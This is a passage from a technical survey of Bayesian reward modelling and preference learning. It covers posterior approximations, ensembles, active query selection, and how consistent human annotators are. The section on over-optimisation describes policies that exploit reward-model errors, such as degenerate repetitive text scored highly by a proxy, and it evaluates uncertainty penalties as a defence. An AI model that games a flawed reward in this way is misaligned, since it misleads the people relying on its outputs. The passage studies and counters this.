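Both $A$ and $\theta_*$ come from a short run of ordinary training on eight labelled comparisons. The method then keeps a Gaussian posterior over $z$ and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter. A Kalman filter gives exact updates for linear models with Gaussian noise, and the extended version replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with its tangent at the current estimate.

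Because of two design choices, the draws do not generally converge to the true utilities. First, if no $z$ reproduces the true utilities, the model is misspecified even if the full network could represent them. Second, the filter adds a variance of 0.0001 to every direction of $z$ before each update so that it can keep adapting. If each answer supplies information $I$ about a single parameter, that parameter's variance settles near $\sqrt{0.0001/I}$ instead of shrinking to zero. For a utility gap near zero at temperature 1, the standard deviation would stop at about 0.1. This hardly matters in the experiments, which end after 60 further answers.

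#### The experiments

Zhou and Biyik used 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a hand twirling a pen and navigation in a maze. The simulated annotator compared pairs of 50-step segments by total reward under a Bradley-Terry model, choosing the worse segment roughly 5–15% of the time. The learner selected pairs from a pool of 150,000, either at random or by expected information gain. The test set contained 3,000 other pairs.

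They compared PreferenceEKF with four alternatives:

- a deep ensemble, which trains five separate networks;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to imitate a set of samples;
- a Laplace approximation;
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method of drawing samples from a posterior, applied only to the network's last layer.

PreferenceEKF had the best or joint best likelihood. Averaged over the whole run, it led the ensemble by 0.05 (p < 0.001). It led last-layer MCMC by only 0.01 (p = 0.064), but ran in 12 minutes compared with 780 for MCMC. Choosing informative questions instead of random ones improved PreferenceEKF by only 0.01 (p = 0.077), so most of its advantage came from the posterior.

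In the main experiments, the ensemble had five networks while the other methods used 100 posterior samples, and the larger number alone could have explained the difference. Zhou and Biyik therefore repeated the comparison with five samples for every method, and PreferenceEKF still had the highest likelihood. Even with equal numbers, PreferenceEKF can draw five new samples after each answer, whereas the ensemble retrains the same five networks.

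The study also trained policies on the learned rewards. All the methods produced policies that performed about equally well, despite clear differences in likelihood. The simulators contain the true reward of every state, but the study doesn't report how far the learned rewards were from the true ones.

### How approximate posteriors break convergence

For most neural networks, exact posterior sampling is impractical. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, ask what happens when a learner samples from an approximation $Q$ instead of the exact posterior $\Pi$. They study numerical rewards, but their arguments carry over to comparisons. They measure the error by the $\alpha$-divergence,

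$$D_\alpha(\Pi,Q) = \frac{1-\int \pi(u)^\alpha q(u)^{1-\alpha}\,du}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\pi$ and $q$ are the two densities. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$, which is large when $Q$ omits utilities that the exact posterior considers plausible. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it becomes $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$, which is large when $Q$ includes utilities that the exact posterior has ruled out.

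#### Draws that stay too wide

Suppose coffee is better than tea, and an approximation $Q$ divides the density of the exact posterior $\Pi$ by 1.05 wherever coffee comes first and moves the freed probability to utilities that put tea first. $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ is at most 0.049, but at least 4.8% of draws from $Q$ put tea first, however much data the learner has. Phan and colleagues prove that such an approximation exists for every $\alpha > 0$ and every positive limit on the error. More exploration doesn't help, because the exact posterior already gives the right answer and the error comes from the sampling.

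A limit on $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ does prevent this. If the limit is $\varepsilon$, then for any set $A$ of wrong utilities,

$$Q(A) \le \frac{\varepsilon + \log 2}{\log(1/\Pi(A))} .$$

So if the exact posterior concentrates on the truth, the approximate draws also converge to it, though possibly very slowly. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a one-in-a-million chance that an exact draw is wrong, the bound still allows 8.6% of approximate draws to be wrong.

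#### Draws that stop the learning

When the learner picks its own comparisons, the exact posterior $\Pi$ may never concentrate. Suppose $\Pi$ initially gives tea a 90% chance of being better than coffee, and the approximation $Q$ leaves out all utilities that rank coffee first. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ is then only $\log(1/0.9) = 0.105$. Both draws from $Q$ select tea, so the person only ever compares tea with itself. $\Pi$ stays at 90%, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.105, and the learner never discovers that coffee is better, even if it is. Phan and colleagues prove the equivalent result for numerical rewards whenever $\alpha < 1$, provided that trying the worse option reveals nothing about the gap.

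Mean-field variational inference, which ignores correlations between parameters, can cause this kind of failure. Suppose a person has compared coffee with tea 1,000 times and juice with water 1,000 times, but has never compared drinks from different pairs. The true utilities are 0.4 for coffee, 0.3 for tea, 0 for juice and −0.3 for water. With $\lambda = 1$ and a noise variance of ¼, the posterior mean puts juice 0.10 ahead of coffee, because the prior centres each pair on zero. The exact posterior standard deviation of that difference is 0.50, so 42% of draws put coffee ahead of juice. The mean-field standard deviation is 0.022, so only about four draws in a million put coffee ahead. A learner using the exact posterior would compare coffee with juice in about half of all rounds and soon correct the mistake, while the mean-field learner would compare them about once in 130,000 rounds.

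Ensembles can get stuck because they have few members. If the exact posterior gives coffee a 20% chance of being best, there is a 33% chance that five independent samples all rank tea first. An ensemble that keeps those five members will compare only tea with tea. If five new samples are drawn each round instead, the chance that none ranks coffee first in ten rounds is about 1 in 70,000.

A Gaussian posterior that is too narrow by a constant factor never rules out an option completely, but that option may not be drawn again for a very long time. Suppose unlucky early answers have put tea ahead by two standard deviations of the exact posterior. The two draws in a round then disagree about once every 22 rounds if they come from the exact posterior. If the standard deviation is 0.3 times the correct value, as in one of the simulations by Phan and colleagues, they disagree about once in 38 billion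 rounds. The tuned Laplace posterior in Dueling Posterior Sampling used a factor of 0.1, which may have worked in short simulations because early mistakes were rare or because random transitions kept producing informative comparisons.

Particle methods represent the posterior by a finite set of weighted candidate utilities. If the set never changes, the draws can at best converge to the candidate that fits the choices most closely. A grid of a thousand candidates has between five and six values per dimension with four features, but fewer than two with twelve, as in RiverSwim. The method therefore needs to keep generating new candidates near those that fit well.

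#### Repairs

Phan and colleagues prove that occasional random choices restore low regret when $\alpha \le 0$, even if the limit on the error is large. The probability of a random choice must tend to zero, but slowly enough that the learner makes infinitely many. They tested this with 50 options over 3,000 rounds, making a random choice with probability $50/t$ in round $t$. The random choices reduced the regret of both mean-field inference and an ensemble of five models. In a smaller test with two options, they didn't help when the posterior was 4.5 times too wide.

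A preference learner would need random pairs instead of random single options. If it chooses a random pair at step $t$ with probability proportional to $1/t$, the number of random pairs after $n$ steps grows only like $\log n$. This is enough for an exact posterior but not for the widened posterior, so a rate such as $1/\sqrt t$ would be safer.

Better approximations can make random choices unnecessary. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, prove that posterior sampling with linear numerical rewards keeps its usual regret rate if two different $\alpha$-divergences are bounded. The bound at some $\alpha \ge 1$ stops the approximation from leaving out the best option, and the bound at some $\alpha \le 0$ stops it from favouring an option that the exact posterior has ruled out. They also describe work on Langevin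 sampling, a form of MCMC, in which the approximation error vanishes as data accumulate. The error of the Laplace approximation also vanishes for linear utilities under the conditions of the Bernstein-von Mises theorem.

### What a simulated annotator cannot test

If researchers generate answers from the same Bradley-Terry model that they fit, some utilities in the model are certain to explain the answers. The simulation can reveal poor approximations, too little data or badly chosen comparisons, but not that people follow a different link function, judge decisions by regret or disagree with one another. Zhou and Biyik's simulations have this limitation. Novoseller and colleagues partly avoid it by fitting a linear regression to logistic choices, which makes their model misspecified. However, they measure only reward, so their results don't show how the misspecification affects the utilities.

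Researchers could simulate annotators who have known utilities but break the model's assumptions. For example, they could mix two groups with opposite preferences, as in the divided population, and measure how far the draws are from the mean utilities. They could also hide part of each trajectory from the annotator. Such tests would show how a method responds to a particular error, but not how common that error is among real people.

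Zhou and Biyik also tested the five methods on preference labels from crowd workers. None predicted these labels well, and none did better with informative questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences from one another, which a single Gaussian posterior cannot represent. Carelessness or a wrong link function could also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. Because the workers' true utilities are unknown, the experiment also cannot show how far the learned utilities were from them.

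## Experiments with language-model reward models

Zhou and Biyik's reward networks had just over 4,000 parameters. A reward model for text usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it can have billions. Its main part, the backbone, turns a prompt and a response into an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. A small final part, the head, turns the embedding into an estimated utility. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* that computing the exact posterior is intractable for nearly all reward models of this size. Experiments therefore approximate it, and most of them measure whether the responses get better, not whether the utilities are right.

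### Putting a posterior on a reward model

The simplest method keeps the backbone fixed and places a Gaussian prior on the weights of a linear head. The embedding then serves as the feature vector of the earlier sections, and each comparison contributes a difference vector $x_i$. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several such methods, gives the Laplace approximation for this case. The inverse covariance of the head's weights is

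$$H = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,x_i x_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad w_i = p_i(1-p_i),$$

which is the logistic information matrix plus a ridge term. The weights $w_i$ change with every new estimate, so *RewardUQ* sets them all to 1 to save computation. Since the true values are at most ¼, this makes the posterior's standard deviation no more than about half of what it should be in well-tested directions. A scaling factor can correct that on average, but lopsided comparisons still count for too much.

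The free constant can also inflate the estimated uncertainty in a comparison. *RewardUQ* computes a standard deviation for each response separately and adds the two to bound the difference between the responses' rewards. For the three drinks after 34, 34 and 33 comparisons, with $\lambda = 1$, the unweighted formula gives coffee and tea a standard deviation of 0.58 each, nearly all of it from the all-ones direction. The sum is 1.17, but the standard deviation of coffee minus tea is only 0.14. In a language model, the features that two responses share because they answer the same prompt have the same effect as the all-ones direction. Computing the standard deviation from the difference vector avoids the problem.

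A second method allows the backbone to change a little. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix alone and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, train such a model in the ordinary way and then fit a Laplace approximation to the adapter's parameters. To get from parameters to utilities, they replace the network with its tangent at the trained parameters. The utility of a response then has variance

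$$\Lambda = g^\top \Sigma\, g,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the parameters and $g$ is the gradient of the response's utility with respect to them. The gradient thus takes the place of the embedding.

Ensembles are the most common way to approximate the posterior. A developer trains several heads, adapters or whole models, and samples from the "posterior" by picking one at random. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses ten small networks that share one frozen backbone. Each starts from different random weights, and training penalises it for moving away from them. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe this as an epistemic neural network, a network with an extra input, the epistemic index, that selects one of many plausible utility functions.

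A linear model shows how close such an ensemble comes to a posterior. With $M$ for the design matrix including the ridge term, $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the difference vectors, and $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance, the exact posterior covariance splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2 M^{-1} = \sigma^2 M^{-1}X^\top X M^{-1} + \lambda\sigma^2 M^{-2}.$$

The first part of the variance comes from noise in the answers and the second from the prior. Ensemble members that see the same answers and differ only in their starting weights reproduce only the second part. In a direction without data, the second part is the whole variance. After 100 comparisons of coffee with tea, however, it gives a standard deviation 14 times too small for the difference between their utilities. The draws still converge if the estimate does, but their spread is a poor measure of the estimate's error.

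Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, resample the answers by giving each comparison a random weight of 0 or 2, drawn separately for each ensemble member. The weights have mean 1 and variance 1, so in the linear model they approximately reproduce the missing noise term.

Some newer designs make part of the network random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) represents uncertainty about the model with random final-layer weights and ambiguity in the preferences with random latent features. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) trains a model to infer a posterior from a few demonstrations in its input, so the posterior can change without retraining.

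### Why the eigenvalue condition is hard to apply

With a frozen backbone and a linear head, the minimum eigenvalue usually grows too slowly for the draws to converge. Suppose the embedding has 4,096 features and people have made 62,000 comparisons, the size of the UltraFeedback training set in *RewardUQ*. If every difference vector had length 1 and the vectors were spread evenly across all directions, each direction would receive about 15 units of data before applying the logistic weights.

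Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount of data in the $k$th direction falls in proportion to $1/k^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the data outweigh the ridge term in only 194 of the 4,096 directions, and the weakest direction receives 0.002 units of data. Raising that to 1 unit would take about 28 million comparisons.

The ridge term hides this shortage. The smallest eigenvalue of the full matrix is 1.002, so the software can invert it, and every response gets a finite standard deviation. But in the weakest directions that standard deviation is almost exactly the prior's, so it depends on the developer's choice of $\lambda$ and hardly at all on people's stated preferences.

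If ordinary responses barely vary along these directions, large errors in the corresponding weights barely affect the utilities of those responses. The errors matter once a new policy produces responses that vary a great deal along the same directions.

Training the backbone creates a further difficulty because it changes the features. Suppose 100 comparisons had the difference vector (1, 0) under the old backbone and have (0, 1) under the new one. A design matrix built from the old vectors records all 100 comparisons in the first direction, although they now provide information only about the second. A developer can recompute all the embeddings after each update, which takes considerable compute, but no theorem in the earlier sections covers a feature map that depends on the answers.

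Freezing the backbone leaves uncertainty about the features out of the posterior. In *RewardUQ*, the frozen-backbone methods did much better when the backbone came from Skywork, a family of reward models trained on about 26 million preference pairs, than when it came from a general language model. Those pairs shaped the features but do not appear in $H$, and neither do any mistakes they introduced. If the features cannot express the true utilities, more data with the same features leads only to the closest approximation they can express.

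Memory limits can also break the condition. Dwaracherla and colleagues train on a buffer of the latest 3,200 comparisons, so the information in the buffer eventually stops growing, although the network's weights may retain something from earlier training. They also reduce the penalty for moving away from the starting weights as the total number of answers rises. The ensemble members can therefore come to agree more closely even though the buffer holds no more data.

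### Does the spread match the error?

Gleave and Irving ran an early test of whether disagreement among an ensemble's members indicates where its estimates are wrong. They fine-tuned language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, randomly reinitializing the last layer for each member. The training set contained 92,858 comparisons.

In Gleave and Irving's first experiment, a 417-million-parameter model selected the 4,096 human answers it was trained on, picking one comparison from 16 at each step. One selection rule, a form of posterior sampling, drew an ensemble member at random and took the comparison that this member rated highest. Another took the comparison on which the members disagreed most. Neither rule led to significantly higher accuracy on test data than random selection. However, the rules could only choose among existing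 pairs of summaries, which Gleave and Irving acknowledge might have been about equally informative.

Gleave and Irving's second experiment comes closer than most to a test of recovered utilities. They trained one model on all the human data and treated its choice probabilities as the truth. They then generated answers from this model and trained ensembles on some of them. For every comparison, they measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence from the known probabilities. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance rose from 0.25 with three members to at most 0.36 with 42. They conclude that the uncertainty estimates are of low quality, and suspect that the members are too similar because they all start from one pre-trained model.

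The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Even an exact posterior would give a correlation well below 1, because a wide posterior can be centred close to the truth by luck. If about two-thirds of an exact posterior's variances lay within a factor of 2.7 of the median, the rank correlation would be roughly 0.3 with three ensemble members and a little over 0.4 with 42, not far above what Gleave and Irving found. It would be higher if the variances differed more. The correlation also ignores scale, so it would be the same if all the ensemble's standard deviations were ten times too small.

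Ensemble members may still be too similar to one another. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), which does not study reward models, finds that heads sharing one frozen feature map can converge to the same function. Penalizing the covariance between their outputs restores much of the diversity, but whether this improves the detection of unfamiliar inputs depends on the quality of the features.

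#### Calibration and joint predictions

Gleave and Irving's models were well calibrated, so about 70% of the choices they predicted with 70% confidence were right. A well-calibrated model can still have the wrong utilities. Suppose the true probability is 50% for half of all comparisons and 70% for the other half. A model that predicts 60% for every comparison is perfectly calibrated, but each prediction is off by 10 percentage points.

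Joint predictions, which cover several answers at once, can separate uncertainty from noise. Suppose a learner doesn't know whether someone chooses A over B 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. It should give A a 50% chance of being chosen once, just as it would for a person who chooses at random. But it should give A a 41% chance of being chosen twice in a row, compared with 25% for the random chooser. Dwaracherla and colleagues scored their models on joint predictions after 40,000 queries. The ensemble did much better than a single network, although the two were about equally good at predicting single answers. The result shows that disagreement among the ensemble's members is informative, but it doesn't show that each draw is close to the true utilities.

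*RewardUQ*, the broadest recent study, compared four kinds of reward model: a Bayesian linear head, an ensemble of small networks, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, and a model with dropout. It trained them on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The linear head had the highest score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method.

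In the two model sizes that *RewardUQ* examined for calibration, the average error was less than 0.1 for predicted probabilities and less than 0.01 for their bounds. The second figure is easy to achieve because the measure only penalises bounds that exclude the observed rate. An interval from 0 to 1 for every comparison would have no error. The study therefore also scores each model on how often its intervals for two responses do not overlap and whether it then ranks the responses correctly. All of these measures use comparison labels, so they test predicted choices and order rather than distance from known utilities.

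Accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar data. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tested two earlier uncertainty-aware models on ordinary chat and on five specialised datasets far from their training data. The models' average uncertainty was about the same on the chat data and all five specialised datasets, although it should have been higher on the specialised ones.

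### Fewer queries for the same win rate

Dwaracherla and colleagues provided the first strong evidence that posterior sampling can reduce the number of human answers needed to train language models. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model generated 100 responses, and the learner picked two to compare. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the human's choice, which was drawn at random according to the Bradley-Terry model. Repeating a query would give the same answer about 62% of the time, so the average logistic weight was 0.19, not far below the maximum of 0.25.

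The learner used Wu and Liu's double draw, except that when both draws selected the same response, it redrew the second up to 30 times and, if the two still matched, picked a response at random. It therefore never compared the apparent winner with itself, and it kept gaining information, unlike the learner in the two-option example with a million rounds.

To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues had the reward model choose the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and computed how often the simulated person preferred that choice to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double posterior sampling achieved the highest win rate. Random pairs took 30,000 queries to reach a win rate that it matched with about a tenth as many. A rule called infomax, which picks the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the ensemble, improved quickly at first but later fell far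 behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept refining its utility estimates for responses already known to be poor.

Win rate tests whether the best responses rank highest, which is close to the weakest sense of recovery. The study goes further for one pair of responses, whose true choice probability is 57.5%, equivalent to a utility gap of 0.30. After 40,000 queries, the ensemble predicted a probability above one half, while a learner without uncertainty estimates predicted one below it. This comparison still tests only whether each learner identified the better response, and one prompt cannot show how accurate the utilities are in general.

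Fixed candidates also limit what this method can achieve. Liu and colleagues trained the language model alongside a reward model, which was an ensemble of heads on a frozen backbone. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and needed two to five times fewer queries than with random pairs to reach the same win rate. When they kept the language model fixed, as Dwaracherla and colleagues had done, the win rate stopped improving once the reward model had converged.

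They also compared three ways of choosing the pair:

| Rule | Quality of the responses shown during learning | Quality of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best response under each of two draws | best | slowest to improve |
| Best under one draw, plus the response whose comparison with it is most uncertain | intermediate | fastest to improve |
| The most uncertain pair | worst | intermediate |

This matches the conflict in the earlier proofs between keeping regret low and gaining information. A learner that serves users while it learns benefits from showing two good responses, while one that pays annotators can use a poor response if it is informative. The simulated person in these experiments always preferred the response with the higher score, and without noise in the answers, the study could not have recovered the size of the utility gaps even with unlimited data.

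#### Exploration at a larger scale

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest savings so far. The experiments use a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts, and a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulates the choices. The epistemic network has a main head and 100 pairs of small networks. In each pair, one network keeps its random starting weights and the other learns from the choices. The utility under index $z$ is the main head's output plus the outputs of the $z$th pair. The fixed networks keep the utilities different across indices where there are no data. The epistemic network increases the number of parameters by well under 5%.

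The learner generates 16 responses to each prompt and requests a preference between the two whose choice probability varies most across the 100 ensemble members. This method is infomax, not posterior sampling. It may work better here than in the study by Dwaracherla and colleagues because the responses come from a policy that keeps improving, so fewer are plainly poor.

The method matched the win rate of ordinary training on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. Ordinary training gathers all its data from the initial policy, while the new method updates both the policy and the reward model after every 64 choices and also uses information-directed selection of pairs. The updates helped even without uncertainty estimates, and information-directed selection improved the results further.

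Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would achieve as much as a billion do with ordinary training. To get this figure, they extend the curve for ordinary training to 5,000 times its largest dataset, using a formula in which the win rate keeps rising towards 100%. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, win rates did level off, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their reward model. The tenfold saving was measured, at least for simulated people, but the 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation.

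The simulator assigns a known utility to every response, so Asghari and colleagues could have compared the sampled utility differences with the true ones, but they report only win rates. Their learner would also be hard to analyse with a design matrix, because the backbone keeps training with the main head, which changes the embeddings after the small networks have been fitted to them.

Other recent work chooses pairs for different purposes. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes methods that maximise the determinant of the information matrix in embedding space, which favours pairs whose utility difference is still uncertain. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) introduces two rules, one a variant of double posterior sampling, that favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Such pairs can be good for training a policy but are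 poor for estimating logistic utilities, because the outcomes of the comparisons are too predictable.

### Over-optimisation as a test of recovery

A policy that maximises estimated utility also favours the responses whose utility the reward model overestimates most. This leads to what is usually called reward over-optimisation, where the estimated utility keeps rising while the true utility falls. Checking for over-optimisation is a demanding test of whether the true utilities have been recovered, because it covers responses that seldom appear in held-out data.

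Best-of-$n$ sampling is the simplest example of the effect. A language model generates $n$ responses, and the one that the reward model scores highest is selected. Suppose that ordinary responses have true utilities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model scores them perfectly. One response in 1,000 has a fault that no comparison has tested, such as endless repetition. Its true utility is −2, but the reward model scores it 6. The standard formula for the KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

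| Responses sampled ($n$) | KL divergence | Chance of choosing a faulty response | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | more than 99.9% | −2.00 |

On random pairs of responses this reward model ranks at least 99.8% correctly, so a test of held-out accuracy would find almost nothing wrong.

The posterior can prevent the failure only if it is wide enough at the faulty responses. Suppose the learner subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate, and ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the faulty response has a standard deviation of 2, its score falls from 6 to 2, and with 1,000 samples some ordinary response almost certainly scores higher. If its standard deviation is 0.5, its score falls only to 5 and is still the highest. The penalty corrects for missing data, but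 not for errors where the posterior is narrow around a wrong value. These errors can come from a wrong preference model, poor features or an approximation that understates the uncertainty.

Averaging over the posterior does not provide the same protection. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the utility $r$ of a response as random and shows that one natural Bayesian average inflates the effective utility of uncertain responses. The average is over $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. For a Gaussian posterior with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, it gives an effective utility of

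$$m + \frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $s = 2$, the faulty response would gain another 2 points. Such optimism is useful during exploration because it directs queries to responses whose utilities are uncertain. But it also makes a policy that nobody checks favour the responses with the least evidence behind them.

#### When a penalty helped

Yang and colleagues tested uncertainty penalties with known utilities. A seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the true utilities and labelled the data for a 70-million-parameter "proxy" model. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model then produced 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the proxy selected the best of $n$.

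As $n$ increased, the proxy's score for the selected responses always rose, but the gold score eventually fell, so the proxy did not recover the gold utilities for the responses it rated highest. Subtracting a multiple of the Laplace approximation's standard deviation or variance from the proxy's score improved the gold scores. An ensemble of proxies without this penalty also did much better than a single proxy, and an ensemble with the penalty did better still.

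Reinforcement learning can push a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ sampling. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the policy ended up repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality", which the proxy scored at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9. They claim in their conclusion that the penalty also works in reinforcement learning, but all the comparisons they report between penalised and unpenalised models use best-of-$n$ sampling.

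Other methods compute the penalty from embeddings alone, which costs less than an ensemble. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) derives it from the reward model's last layer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers every error $\Delta$ in the head's weights for which $\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta \le B$, where $\Sigma$ describes how embeddings vary among the responses of the model before reinforcement learning. For a response with embedding $h$, the worst such error lowers the utility by

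$$\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}.$$

This has the same form as the standard deviation from a Bayesian linear head. But $\Sigma$ describes the responses the model tends to produce, whereas a design matrix describes the differences between responses that people have judged. A feature can vary widely from prompt to prompt and still be the same in both responses of every comparison. The penalty for that feature would then be small even though the comparisons provide no information about its value.

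#### Where it did not

A penalty for uncertainty changes which response is chosen only if the uncertainty differs between responses. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* found that two models were equally uncertain about familiar and unfamiliar data. With either model, the penalty would lower the scores of familiar and unfamiliar responses by about the same amount, so unfamiliar responses would keep their advantage.

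Errors that all members of an ensemble share are harder to correct. Yang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but that a policy can still exploit all the members at once. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Shun Zhang and colleagues, in which ensembles of LoRA adapters helped about as much as ensembles of whole models, while ensembles that differed only in their last layer brought limited improvement. Members that share a backbone all miss what it misses. If the embedding does not distinguish a confident falsehood from a correct answer, every head gives the two the same utility, and the spread between the heads does not reveal the error.

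## Studies with human respondents

Researchers cannot observe a real person's utilities directly, so they can only test learned utilities against further behaviour. They can check whether people repeat their answers, whether different people agree, whether the model predicts new answers, whether choices among several options are consistent, and whether people prefer the option that the model ranks first, but utilities that pass any one of these checks can still be wrong.

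### Repeating a choice

If a person's utilities stay fixed, how often they repeat their answers measures the noise in their choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a measurement. Participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past queries. In each pair, one response was written with access to personal memories and the other without. Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers.

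| First answer | Same response preferred again | Repeat rate | Implied choice probability | Implied logistic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.80 | 1.39 |

The last two columns come from a short calculation. Suppose people repeat their own choice on a close pair 70% of the time, and let $p$ be the probability of choosing the better option. If the two answers are independent, they match when both favour the better option or both favour the worse one:

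$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.7, \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2\times0.7-1}}{2} = 0.816 .$$

A repeat rate of 70% means the person picks the better option about four times out of five (0.816). With temperature 1, the logistic gap is $\log(0.816/0.184) = 1.49$.

The implied gaps in the table are probably too small, because participants could also answer "about the same", and giving that answer on the second occasion counted as a failure to repeat. The samples are also small, so the difference between "slightly" and "much" is only about 1.4 standard errors, even if all the comparisons are independent.

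An average repeat rate also doesn't show how much pairs differ. If people were certain about 40% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, they would repeat 70% of their answers, but no pair would have a gap of 1.49.

People's ratings are somewhat inconsistent even when taste plays little part. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning.

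Researchers often avoid pairs with similar utilities because the answers are unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on "much better" answers, and *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* made the robot behaviours more different because users struggled to choose between similar ones. But if the noise is logistic, a comparison at the utility gap implied by "slightly better" gives about 1.6 times as much information about utilities as one at the gap implied by "much better".

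### Noise or a change of mind

The calculation assumes that utilities stayed the same for three days. But someone who never makes an error, and whose preference between two close options has a 30% chance of reversing every three days, would also give the same answer 70% of the time after three days. Only repeating the questions at several different delays can separate errors from changes in preference.

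| Days between answers | Repeat rate with fixed utilities and noisy choices | Repeat rate with changing preferences and no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% |
| 6 | 70% | 58% |
| 12 | 70% | 51% |

Memory complicates this test. People asked again after a few minutes may remember their earlier answers, so their consistency would fall with time even if their utilities were fixed.

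The usual posterior cannot detect changes in preference over time because its likelihood ignores the order of the answers. If someone always prefers A in their first 50 comparisons with B and always prefers B in the next 50, the posterior is the same as for someone who was indifferent throughout and chose each option 50 times. A learner that uses posterior sampling may also miss a late change, because once its posterior strongly favors A, it seldom selects comparisons that include B.

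Preferences may shift within a single day. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, studied nine healthy adults using exoskeletons, motorised frames that assist movement. At the same load, participants preferred stronger and earlier elbow assistance after doing 30 unassisted curls. But they did the sessions without prior curls first, so practice or time could also explain the shift. Baek and colleagues include walking speed, load and prior exercise as inputs to the utility function, rather than treating their effects as noise.

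When people try two options far apart in time, their stated preference depends on more than the options. In *Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives*, people with spinal cord injuries used one setting of an implanted stimulator per day and compared it with the previous day's. Their answers could also reflect how each day went or how well they remembered the day before.

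To detect drift, researchers need each person's answers in order. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) points out that public recommendation datasets often lack these sequences and provides a toolkit for collecting them in experiments with people.

### Agreement between people

People disagree partly because their answers are noisy and partly because their tastes differ. Researchers can separate the two by also checking how often each person gives the same answer when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each participant judged responses to their own queries, so the data measure how consistently each person answers but not how often different people agree.

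Annotators whose ratings correlate highly can still disagree about which of two similar responses is better. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated responses from language models, and the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967. If each rating is the response's true quality plus independent normal noise, this correlation means that the noise has a standard deviation 0.18 times that of the quality. Two such annotators would agree on the better response only 54% of the time when the responses differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in quality.

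### Predicting new answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits a logistic model with about a dozen features, such as the relevance of the memories used. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of 291 clear preferences from people whose answers were not in the training data.

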